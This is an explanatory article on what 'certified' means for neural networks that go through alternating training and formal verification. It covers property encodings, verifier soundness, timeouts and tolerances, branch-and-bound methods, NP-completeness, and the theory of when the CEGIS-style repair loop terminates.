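# Certifying a neural network against a logical property: what "certified" means when training and verification alternate

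## Networks, logical properties and the loop of training and checking

Neural network verification applies mathematical proof to trained neural networks. A verification program takes a network and a precise statement about its behaviour, and tries either to prove the statement for every input it covers or to find an input that violates it. The usual motive is safety. Researchers have proposed networks for medical diagnosis, aircraft control and self-driving cars (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023, *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*), where a malfunction can threaten lives.

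Verification can show that a network breaks a rule, but it cannot fix the network, so some researchers alternate it with training. They train a network, check it, retrain it on the failures the check found, and repeat until no failures remain. They then call the network "certified". The strength of that claim depends on exactly what the check proved and what the proof covers.

### A small network and a property

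A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It has layers of hidden units between its input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones.

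Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), give an example small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

N(x) = 2 − max(0, 2x + 8) + 5 · max(0, −3x − 7)

At x = −3 both hidden units produce 2, so the output is 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. The first unit switches on at x = −4 and the second switches off at x = −7/3. The graph of N is a straight line between those points and on either side of them. Larger ReLU networks also compute piecewise-linear functions, but in more dimensions, with flat pieces that meet where a hidden unit switches on or off.

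In this field, a property consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must satisfy whenever the input meets the precondition. For the small network, Zavatteri and colleagues choose the property "if x ≤ 0, then N(x) ≤ 0". The input −3 is a counterexample because it meets the precondition, but its output, 10, breaks the postcondition. Inputs above zero cannot be counterexamples, whatever the network outputs, because they don't meet the precondition.

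Realistic properties have the same form. The same researchers trained a controller that scores eight possible actions of a robot in a room with people and animals. One of their rules requires mopping the floor to get the lowest score whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. For image classifiers, the standard property is local robustness, which requires every picture that differs from a given picture by at most a small amount ε to receive the same label.

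### Testing many inputs and proving a claim about all of them

Suppose a tester tries a thousand values of x between −2.4 and 0 on the small network, and all of them pass. The property is still false, because it fails for every x below −41/17 (about −2.41). Each pass shows only that the property holds at the value tested, so no number of passes in this range would reveal the failure at −3.

If the precondition is narrowed to −2 ≤ x ≤ 0, the first hidden unit is on and the second is off throughout the interval, so the network reduces to N(x) = −2x − 6. Its output falls from −2 at x = −2 to −6 at x = 0, so it is never positive. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, including those nobody would think to test. The network is therefore certified for the narrow property but not for the wide one.

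The gap between testing and proof widens as a network takes more inputs, because the space to search grows so fast. If the counterexamples fill one millionth of the domain, 100,000 random tests will miss all of them about nine times in ten. People who look for failures on purpose also do not search at random. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust networks, describes a recurring pattern in the research on adversarial examples (inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that alter a network's output). Someone proposes a defence and shows that it withstands the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it.

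### Verifiers and falsifiers

A *falsifier* is a fast search program that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. It works like a parent checking a carpet for sewing needles with a quick look and a sweep of the hand. Finding a needle settles the question, but the parent learns little from finding nothing.

A *verifier* is *sound* if its answer "no counterexample exists" is always true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles the question. A verifier that is sound but not complete is like a metal detector used to search a carpet for a needle. If the detector stays quiet over the whole carpet, there is no needle. If it beeps, the cause may be a needle or a nail in the floorboards, and the question stays open. Lifting the carpet at every beep would make the search complete. A detector with a flat battery is unsound because it stays quiet even over a needle,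 and nobody can tell that quiet from a real all-clear.

The qualification "given enough time" matters in practice. In the field's annual contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails, or run out of time. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and none for an undecided one, and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

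Papers can classify the same program differently because they apply the words "sound" and "complete" to different answers it gives. One example is a program that searches for adversarial examples by following the slope of the network's output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, classify such a search as complete but not sound. They treat "found nothing" as a verdict that the property is true, so the search never rejects a true property but often accepts a false one. Boetius and colleagues classify the same kind of search as sound but incomplete, because they judge it by the counterexamples it returns, all of which are real, though it may miss others.

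### Once around the loop

Zavatteri and colleagues split a dataset of input-output pairs into training, validation and test sets and train a network in the ordinary way. They then encode the network and the property as a system of constraints whose solutions are exactly the counterexamples to the property, and pass this system to a verifier. If the system has no solution, the network is certified for the property and the loop ends.

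If the system has a solution, that solution is a counterexample, and the method uses it to make new training data. In the small example, the verifier might return x = −3, for which the network outputs 10. The input stays fixed, so the method looks for the nearest output that satisfies the postcondition, using the shift s of smallest magnitude for which 10 + s ≤ 0. This gives s = −10 and the new training pair (−3, 0). The method also samples points around this pair, keeps those that satisfy the postcondition, adds them and the pair to the training set, and trains again. The verifier then checks the new network.

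Choosing the *nearest* acceptable output keeps corrections close to what the network had already learned, which should disturb the rest of its behaviour less. The aim is a network that satisfies the property and loses as little test accuracy as possible compared with one trained on the original data alone. Accuracy matters because a network with a constant output can satisfy many properties and still be useless.

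Retraining does not guarantee that the network will behave correctly on the new data. Training lowers the average error over many examples, so a network that now satisfies the property at −3 may have started to violate it at −5. Each round of training also changes the weights, so anything the verifier proved about parts of the previous network no longer applies, and verification must start again. A certificate at the end of the loop covers only the final network, and it no longer applies if an engineer later fine-tunes that network, even slightly.

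Adding corrected examples to the training set is only one way to remove counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues, who call the loop "counterexample-guided repair", list others: special network architectures, training under explicit constraints, and using a verifier to compute new weights directly. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin discuss a method of the last type in a sequel to their paper, subtitled *Initial Results and Open Research Lines* (2024). The method keeps a list of all counterexamples found so far and searches for a change of weights that corrects them all at once. This takes so much computation that the method changes only the network's last layer.

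### Where the loop came from

The loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of computer programs. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), built a system for programmers who know the general form of a fast program but not its details. The programmer writes a sketch, a program with holes in it, and a slow but obviously correct program that serves as the specification. In one example, the program must mark the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so that 1010 0111 yields 0000 1000. The programmer suspects that the answer has the form `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where `~` flips every bit, `&` keeps the 1s that appear on both sides, and each `??` is a hole. The system fills the holes with 0 and 1.

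One solver looks for hole values that make the sketch agree with the specification on a short list of inputs, which begins with a single random input. A second solver looks for any input on which the completed program still disagrees with the specification. If it finds one, that input joins the list and the first solver tries again. If there is none, the program is correct on every input. The hardest case the researchers tried was a component of the AES encryption standard, with tables of 32,768 unknown bits. Solving it took 655 rounds and about an hour, most of it spent on verification. The component takes 256 bits of input, so a few hundred well-chosen inputs were enough to find a program that is correct on all 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs.

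In 2006 the group described its search as "counterexample-driven". *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) uses the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, and extends the method to programs with several parts running at once. "Inductive" refers to how the first solver generalises from examples.

Neural networks fit this scheme imperfectly. The program synthesiser finds hole values that are right on every input collected so far, or proves that none exist, but training a network gives no such guarantee, even for the training examples. The original loop must also end, because a finite program has finitely many possible inputs and each can turn up as a counterexample only once. That argument does not apply to a network that takes real numbers, since it has infinitely many possible inputs.

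Pulina and Tacchella described an early use of counterexamples to retrain a network in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). Their network had three hidden units, with a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU, and predicted one coordinate of an industrial robot's hand position from the angles of its six joints. They trained it on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre, and wanted to prove that its predictions would never leave that range. The network was good by ordinary standards, with an estimated error of 2.4 centimetres, but the verifier found joint angles for which the prediction was more than 0.55 metres from the centre. The tightest range the researchers could prove was ±0.575 metres.

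Pulina and Tacchella's verifier worked on a coarsened copy of the network, in which boxes enclose the smooth curve of each hidden unit. If the coarsened copy stays within bounds, so does the real network, but a violation in the copy may be a *spurious* counterexample, an artefact of the boxes. They guessed that spurious counterexamples mark weak spots in the real network too, so they took one, looked up the correct position in the simulator, added it to the training set and retrained. The provable range shrank to ±0.4 metres. Ten control networks, each trained with one randomly chosen extra example instead, reached ranges between ±0.47 and ±0.6. Adding a second counterexample brought the range to ±0.355, almost the target.

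This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one robot arm and one very small network, and it depended on a simulator that could supply the right answers. When the researchers automated the procedure and used the network's own output as the label, the provable range was ±0.45 metres, better than ±0.575 but still 28% wider than they wanted. In some cases, after adding one example and retraining, they could no longer prove a bound they had previously proved. In later versions of the loop, Zavatteri and colleagues instead retrain on the network's real violations and correct the output before adding it to the data.

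### Other things that "certified" can mean

In aviation or medicine, a certified product is usually one that an authority has approved. Computer scientists often have this sense in mind when they explain why their work matters, but in their technical definitions they use the word for several different things. Brau and colleagues warn that research communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently.

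From here on, "certified" without a qualifier means, as it does for Zavatteri and colleagues, that a verifier has proved that one fixed network satisfies one stated property for every input the property covers. The result is yes or no, and it is incomplete without the names of the network and the property.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines *certified accuracy* as the percentage of inputs in a validation set for which a verifier proves robustness within a given region around the input. It is the main measure in research on certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds during training to make the finished network easier to verify. If certified accuracy is 60%, the verifier succeeded on 60 of every 100 inputs. The other 40 may have counterexamples, or the verifier may have been too weak to rule them out. Researchers often also report the percentage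 of inputs for which a falsifier finds no counterexample using a strong attack. Because the attack can miss counterexamples, this figure is an upper bound on the percentage of inputs that are robust, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes the certified rate, which counts every input with a proof of robustness, from verified robust accuracy, which counts only those that the network also classifies correctly. The two can differ greatly, since a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust and has a certified rate of 100%, but its verified robust accuracy is only the proportion of pictures that show cats. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate of robustness establishes that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong about a picture stays wrong throughout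 the certified region.

Brau and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a radius around a given input within which the predicted class cannot change. Some networks are designed with a known limit L (the Lipschitz constant) on how fast the output scores can change as the input changes. For these networks, finding the radius takes little extra computation and no separate verifier. For Euclidean distance, the radius is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by L times the square root of 2. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the certified radius is about 0.99.

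*Randomized smoothing* yields a weaker kind of certificate. It runs an existing classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and returns the most frequently predicted class. The certified radius of this smoothed classifier grows with the margin by which that class leads. But the margin is estimated from a finite number of noisy trials, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and higher confidence requires more computation. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

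A *neural certificate* is a network that itself serves as a proof about a system. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, explains the idea with Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to show that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of the system a number, rather like stored energy, that is lowest at the resting point and falls along every path towards it. If such a function exists, the system is stable. Engineers used to construct Lyapunov functions by hand. Abate and others train a network to act as one in a CEGIS loop, where the learner fits the network to sample states and the verifier checks the required conditions over the whole range of states. The same procedure can produce barrier functions, which show that a system never enters a dangerous region. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification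 in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) distinguishes certifying a network from using one as a certificate, under the headings "certificates for neural networks" and "neural networks as certificates".

The certificates *for* networks in that pair are *machine-checkable proofs*, which guard against errors by the verifier. Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and most of them calculate with rounded numbers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but a verdict that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work with a verifier that records each division of the problem into cases and, for every final case, a list of numbers that shows a contradiction in the constraints. A separate and much simpler program can then check the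 record. Few verifiers produce such a record so far, and without one, calling a network "certified" means trusting the verifier. One obstacle is the size of the records. Isac and colleagues made them 37% to 82% smaller by removing steps that the final argument did not need, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer to run.

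## What a proof of "no counterexample" establishes

Zavatteri and colleagues define "certified" with three logical formulas. F_N(x, y) is true exactly when the network N turns the input x into the output y. F_pre(x) is true when x meets the precondition, and F_post(x, y) is true when the output satisfies the postcondition. N is certified for the property if the formula

(F_N(x, y) ∧ F_pre(x)) ⇒ F_post(x, y)

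is *valid*, meaning true for every x and y. Here ∧ stands for "and" and ⇒ for "implies"; below, ∨ stands for "or" and ¬ for "not".

Solvers search for values that make a formula true, so the researchers give them the negation instead:

F_N(x, y) ∧ F_pre(x) ∧ ¬F_post(x, y)

The solutions to the loop's system of constraints are the counterexamples. If there are none, the negation of the original formula is unsatisfiable, so the formula is valid. The field's annual contest follows the same convention, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each specification file describes the counterexamples, and a tool certifies that the network has the property by showing that this description is "unsatisfiable", meaning that it has no solution.

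### From a network to a formula

The formulas belong to *linear real arithmetic*, which allows linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Most of a ReLU network fits this language at once, because each unit begins with a weighted sum. Only the ReLU itself needs a translation. The equation a = max(0, b) becomes

a ≥ 0 ∧ a ≥ b ∧ (a = 0 ∨ a = b)

For the small network of the previous section, call the outputs of the two hidden units u and v. The search for a counterexample to "if x ≤ 0, then N(x) ≤ 0" is then a search for numbers x, u, v and y that satisfy all of these constraints:

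- u ≥ 0, u ≥ 2x + 8, and either u = 0 or u = 2x + 8
- v ≥ 0, v ≥ −3x − 7, and either v = 0 or v = −3x − 7
- y = 2 − u + 5v
- x ≤ 0 and y > 0

Without the "either … or" parts, a solver could take x = −1 and v = 1,000 and report a large positive output that the network never produces. These parts are also the only thing that makes the problem hard, because a list of linear inequalities without "or" is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently even with many thousands of variables.

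Some solvers handle the choice with an extra variable that must be 0 or 1 and a constant M larger than any value the unit can reach. Zavatteri and colleagues use one of these solvers, Gurobi, which is commercial. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that a suitable M is guaranteed to exist only if the precondition bounds every input. The toy property "x ≤ 0" doesn't meet this condition because it sets no lower bound on x. The robot controller meets it because the researchers scaled all 28 of its inputs to lie between 0 and 1.

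The same language can express rules that compare two situations. Under another of the robot's rules, the suitability score for mopping the floor when a person is within 0.6 metres must never exceed the score for mopping in any situation where an animal is that close. A counterexample to this rule is a pair of inputs, so Zavatteri and colleagues put two copies of the network into the formula, one for each situation. The copies share their weights but have separate variables, which doubles the number of "either … or" choices.

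### The small network, case by case

The small network has two hidden units, each with two possible states, so there are four combinations to examine. In each combination, the network is a linear function.

| u | v | Inputs in this case | N(x) | Counterexamples to "if x ≤ 0, then N(x) ≤ 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3x − 7 | x ≤ −4 | −15x − 33 | every x ≤ −4 |
| 2x + 8 | −3x − 7 | −4 ≤ x ≤ −7/3 | −17x − 41 | −4 ≤ x < −41/17 |
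| 2x + 8 | 0 | x ≥ −7/3 | −2x − 6 | none, since −2x − 6 > 0 needs x < −3 |
| 0 | 0 | none, since x cannot be both ≤ −4 and ≥ −7/3 | – | none |

The first two rows together give the boundary of −41/17 mentioned earlier, and the other two show that no other input fails. The table therefore locates every counterexample, although a solver needs to find only one to refute the property.

The narrower precondition −2 ≤ x ≤ 0 rules out the first two rows, and the other two contain no counterexamples. All four cases end in a contradiction, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

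The weights are the same in both checks, so only the precondition can change the verdict. The network would also pass with the precondition −2.41 ≤ x ≤ 0, but it would fail with −2.42 ≤ x ≤ 0. Every network is certified under a precondition that no input can meet, such as "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1", because the formula then has no solutions whatever the weights are.

The same thing happens with networks built for a real task. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement for its large lookup table. Each network takes the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes using a verifier called ReluVal to check whether one of these networks advises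 a strong right turn, as it should, at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs held constant. ReluVal found no counterexamples up to about 6,402 feet, but it did find them beyond that. Whether the network passes therefore depends on the range of distances the property covers.

### Bounds and splitting

Checking every combination of ReLU states is infeasible for larger networks. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Modern verifiers instead compute bounds on the network's output over a whole region, and split the problem into cases only when those bounds are too loose.

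The simplest method pushes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. For the small network on −2 ≤ x ≤ 0, the first hidden unit lies between 4 and 8 and the second is always 0, so the output lies between −6 and −2. This proves the narrow property without splitting into cases.

The method fails on an even smaller network:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 1. The property is true, because y is the distance of x from zero. But each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2. This calculation does not account for both units depending on the same x, which would have to be 1 and −1 at once for the sum to be 2. A limit of 2 is too high to prove the property, but it does not refute it either, since no input produces that output.

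Splitting the range at zero fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is always 0 and the sum is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the property holds for the whole range.

Even for this network, which has only two hidden units, a statement can be true on one domain and false on a slightly larger one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, uses the network as its running example and describes its output as always identical to its input. That is true on the range from 0 to 1 that the paper goes on to check, but for negative inputs the output has the opposite sign.

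The general method is called *branch and bound*. A verifier computes a limit for the whole problem. If the limit proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and tries each part, splitting again where necessary. It can split the range of an input, as above, or the state of a hidden unit, with "on" in one part and "off" in the other. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, explain that this is sound because the two parts together cover every possible case. Proving both parts therefore proves the original property, but if any part remains unproved, the whole question stays open.

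Tighter limits reduce the number of splits needed. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describes the method behind α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 contest. The method bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number a to a positive number b, then max(0, z) never rises above the line b(z − a)/(b − a) and never falls below αz for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper lines for the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is 1 because the x cancels out. The lines preserve the connection between the two units, which is lost with plain ranges, so the property follows without a split.

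In deeper networks the lines are also loose, so α,β-CROWN splits too, and it can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. A split usually improves the limit but may not, because the program chooses new lower lines for each part. On five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found that between 96.6% and 99.9% of the program's splits left the limit at least as good as before.

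### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

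Their argument turns a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU computes this clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

For each of the n clauses, the network computes 0 if all three literals are false and 1 otherwise, then adds up the results. A counterexample to the property "the sum is less than n" is then a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

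Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The first gap arises because the inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit meant to keep every input close to one of those values, but the condition they placed on it also admits 1/2. If every input is 1/2, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true, so even a contradictory list of clauses would appear to have a solution. The second gap is that a counterexample might need too many digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange showed that whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too. Their proof guesses the state of each ReLU and leaves the rest to a linear program.

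The repaired result holds even under some tight restrictions on the networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-complete with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four units wide. But if the number of ReLUs cannot exceed some constant, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem.

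NP-completeness concerns the worst case as networks grow and doesn't determine how long a particular query takes. Reluplex chooses between "on" and "off" for a ReLU only after five failed attempts to repair that unit's values in other ways. Katz and colleagues often found that settling about 10% of the ReLUs determined all the others. On the 41 networks for which Reluplex could prove one ACAS Xu property, it needed about 37,000 splits on average, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

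Better algorithms have made verification much faster without changing the theory. On another ACAS Xu property, Reluplex took 61 hours and ReluVal took 47 seconds. The original ACAS Xu runs lasted anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. By the time of *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query.

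Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no verifier can always be sound, complete and fast. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is false, but no comparably short proof is known in general for a true property, because the argument has to cover every case. This is one reason the proof records that Isac and colleagues worked to compress are so large.

### When the verifier gives no answer

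Some queries end in a third verdict, "unknown" or a timeout. Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN usually runs a fast search for counterexamples, then computes bounds once, and then uses branch and bound until the time runs out. The result is inconclusive if part of the problem is still unproved by then and no counterexample has been found.

An inconclusive result is no evidence of safety, not even weak evidence. In 2017 Reluplex ran out of time on five of the ACAS Xu queries that Katz and colleagues tried. Four were about whether a network keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The fifth, known as property 7, was about whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in altitude. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports that a later verifier, nnenum,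 proved the threshold property for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. But both nnenum and a fast falsifier found that the network violates property 7, so counting the timeouts as passes would have certified a faulty network.

A verifier can time out on an easy question. The network y = max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0, so the property y ≤ 0 is true. Suppose a verifier computes a range for each term separately and can only tighten the result by splitting the input range. For positive inputs from a to b, it gets an upper limit of b − a on y. Halving the input range halves the limit but never brings it to 0, so the verifier keeps splitting until it times out. A verifier that tracks that x is the same in both terms proves the property at once.

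An inconclusive result provides neither a certificate nor a counterexample to train on. Zavatteri and colleagues' flow chart shows only two possible results from the verifier, satisfiable and unsatisfiable. A programmer who implements it with the rule "stop when the verifier returns no counterexample" will treat every timeout as a certificate. The loop must stop only when the verifier returns "unsatisfiable".

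The label "unsat" does not always indicate a proof. Kaulen and colleagues report that SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 contest, samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and, if it finds no counterexample, labels the result "unsat (high-confidence but unsound)". For large networks, the contest tool NNV has an optional mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Both kinds of result may be useful, but neither proves that no counterexample exists.

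Other solvers work up to a tolerance, so they prove a slightly different statement. Solvers like Gurobi accept "at least" but not "greater than", so a user looking for outputs above 0 may search for outputs of at least 0.001 instead. If there are none, the proof shows that the output stays below 0.001, not that it stays at or below 0. On the range −2.4118 ≤ x ≤ 0, the small network reaches an output of 0.0006, which violates "N(x) ≤ 0", but this search would miss it. Li and colleagues deliberately include a tolerance of one millionth in one of their examples, because the quantity they check should be negative everywhere except at the system's resting point, where it is exactly 0 and would fail a strict test.

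The solver dReal, which control engineers often use for such problems, applies its tolerance to counterexamples instead of proofs. When it returns "unsatisfiable", the exact formula has no solution, so the certificate is exact. Its other answer means only that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution, so a counterexample may not quite violate the property. What a certificate from any such tool establishes depends on the size of the tolerance and which answer it affects.

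### What one certificate covers

A certificate no longer applies after even a slight change to the network, because the change may break the property. The small network is certified on −41/17 ≤ x ≤ 0, but its output at the left end is exactly 0, and raising the output bias from 2 to 2.001 breaks the property there. This can't be seen from the verdict, which is "unsatisfiable" whether the network satisfies the property comfortably or only just. A certificate also doesn't apply to similar networks. Katz and colleagues proved that one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks advises "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, but they ran that query only on that network, so the proof doesn't cover the other 44.

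A certificate also applies to only one formula on one domain. The proof for −2 ≤ x ≤ 0 does not establish whether the inequality holds outside that interval. The network satisfies it at x = −2.2 but not at x = −3. Because the solver receives only the formula, it cannot check whether the formula expresses what its author meant.

Finally, the formula describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds at almost every step. Most verifiers round too. Katz and colleagues took precautions against rounding errors in Reluplex but wrote that the precautions do not guarantee soundness.

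### Why only the last check counts

The formula used to certify a network contains its weights and the property, but nothing about how the weights were obtained, such as the training data, earlier versions of the network or earlier counterexamples. In the experiments of Zavatteri and colleagues, some networks passed after 2 rounds of training and verification, and one needed 136. Their certificates are equally strong because each rests on a single call to the verifier.

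The 135 earlier rounds give no extra reason to trust the network that passed in round 136, because they checked networks with other weights, all of which failed. Those rounds were a search for suitable weights. They affect how accurate the final network is and how long the work takes, but they are not part of the proof.

A network can also pass without retraining. In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis from Padua, Muraro applied the loop to collision-avoidance networks of the ACAS Xu type and found that some satisfied a property from the start. These networks are as fully certified for that property as those that had to be retrained.

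If the verifier is not perfectly sound, a long search is a slight disadvantage. The loop stops at the first "unsatisfiable", whether or not it is correct, so each faulty network it checks is another chance for a mistake to end the search. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes one faulty network in a thousand, independently each time. The chance of stopping too early is then 0.1% if the loop has to reject one faulty network before it reaches a good one, and about 13% if it has to reject 135. A second, independent verifier can remedy this with comparatively little computation, because it has to check only the final network.

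## Theory: must the loop stop, and after how many rounds?

A certificate comes from the last call to the verifier, so the loop certifies nothing if verification never succeeds. There are much weaker theoretical guarantees that the loop will stop than that its certificates are correct. Proofs of termination exist for finite problems, very simple models and idealised learners. The question appears to be open for ordinary ReLU networks.

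### Finitely many inputs

The original program synthesiser must stop because no input can be a counterexample twice. The same holds for any learner that fits every past counterexample exactly, so if the domain contains K inputs, the loop ends after at most K repairs. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, similarly argue that the loop must end if there are finitely many candidate programs and every counterexample rules out at least one.

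Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so both arguments technically cover neural networks too, but the limits they give are too large to be useful. The usual 32-bit format has about a billion values between 0 and 1. For a network with a single input in that range, a loop that completed one round per second could run for 34 years before it reached the limit. The robot controller of Zavatteri and colleagues has 28 inputs, which gives more than 10²⁵⁰ combinations. Counting candidates also gives too large a limit, since their smallest network has 566 weights and biases, with about 10⁵⁴⁵² possible settings. If the verifier treats inputs as real numbers, there is no limit.

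Network training also violates the assumption that the network fits the data exactly. Zavatteri and colleagues start every round with new random weights and minimise the mean squared error over the whole dataset. If a network misses every output of one corrected pair by 0.5 in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the error rises by only 0.000025. Their networks had a test error of about 0.06 before any repair.

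Even a very small training error can matter, because the nearest acceptable output lies exactly on the limit set by the property. In the toy example, a network retrained on the pair (−3, 0) might output 0.001 at −3. That input is then still a counterexample, and it can come back round after round.

### Does the kind of counterexample matter?

Some verifiers return the first counterexample they find, and others look for a particular kind. In *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), Jha and Seshia first asked whether this choice affects what a CEGIS loop can learn, and their 2015 paper extends the answer. In their model, the learner must identify an unknown target set of natural numbers, which can stand for the correct behaviours of a program. It sees a stream of the set's members and proposes candidate sets. The verifier responds with a number that is in the candidate but not in the target. The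 learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right set, even if it can't tell that it has.

The table compares three restricted verifiers with one that may return any counterexample.

| What the verifier may return | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest counterexample | Can learn exactly the same families of sets | Can learn exactly the same families of sets |
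| Only counterexamples below a fixed number | Can learn fewer | Can learn fewer |
| Only counterexamples smaller than the largest member shown so far | Can learn fewer | Gains some families and loses others |

The first row holds because the learner can find the smallest counterexample itself. If the verifier returns 40, the learner submits each smaller member of its candidate as a one-element set and notes the first one the verifier rejects. This takes at most 40 extra calls. The method works because there are only finitely many natural numbers below 40. The result does not carry over to networks with real inputs, since a range such as 0 to 0.4 contains infinitely many real numbers.

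The last row shows a gain even though the verifier does not return some counterexamples, because its answers depend on the largest member shown so far, which a learner with fixed memory may have lost. Suppose the learner knows that 9 and 27 are never in the target. If the verifier rejects {9} but not {27}, the largest member so far is above 9 and no more than 27. A learner that stores everything gains nothing from this. Zavatteri and colleagues keep every corrected pair, so their loop is closer to the unlimited-memory case.

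For finite classes, Jha and Seshia also give a lower limit on the number of rounds. The limit is the *teaching dimension* of the class, which is the number of examples a perfectly helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest target. No loop can be sure of identifying every target with fewer. For example, if a prize is in one of 100 boxes or in none of them, even the best teacher must open all 100 to show that there is no prize. The limit assumes that only one candidate is correct, but many different networks usually satisfy a property. A loop can therefore succeed at the first check, as it did for some of Muraro's collision-avoidance networks.

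### Repair as an optimisation problem

Boetius and colleagues treat the loop as a method of *robust optimisation*, which looks for the best solution that satisfies infinitely many constraints. Let θ stand for all the weights of a model, and let g(θ, x) be a score that is at least 0 exactly when the model's output at x satisfies the property. The repair problem is then:

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the domain

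J is the objective for the repair, such as the error on the training data or the distance from the original weights. In each round, the learner minimises J subject only to the constraints for the counterexamples found so far. This learner is idealised because it satisfies those constraints exactly. The verifier then returns the worst remaining counterexample, which is the x with the lowest g.

If the loop stops, the result is optimal as well as certified. The final θ has the lowest loss among the models that satisfy the short list of constraints. Any model that satisfies the full list also satisfies the short one, so its loss can't be lower than that of the final θ.

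Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always stops for linear models if the domain is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. Over a square, for example, a linear function is a tilted plane and is lowest at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always one of the four corners. If the verifier returns the same corner twice, the learner has already satisfied the constraint there, so the lowest value of g is at least 0 and the property holds everywhere. The loop therefore needs at most four repairs.

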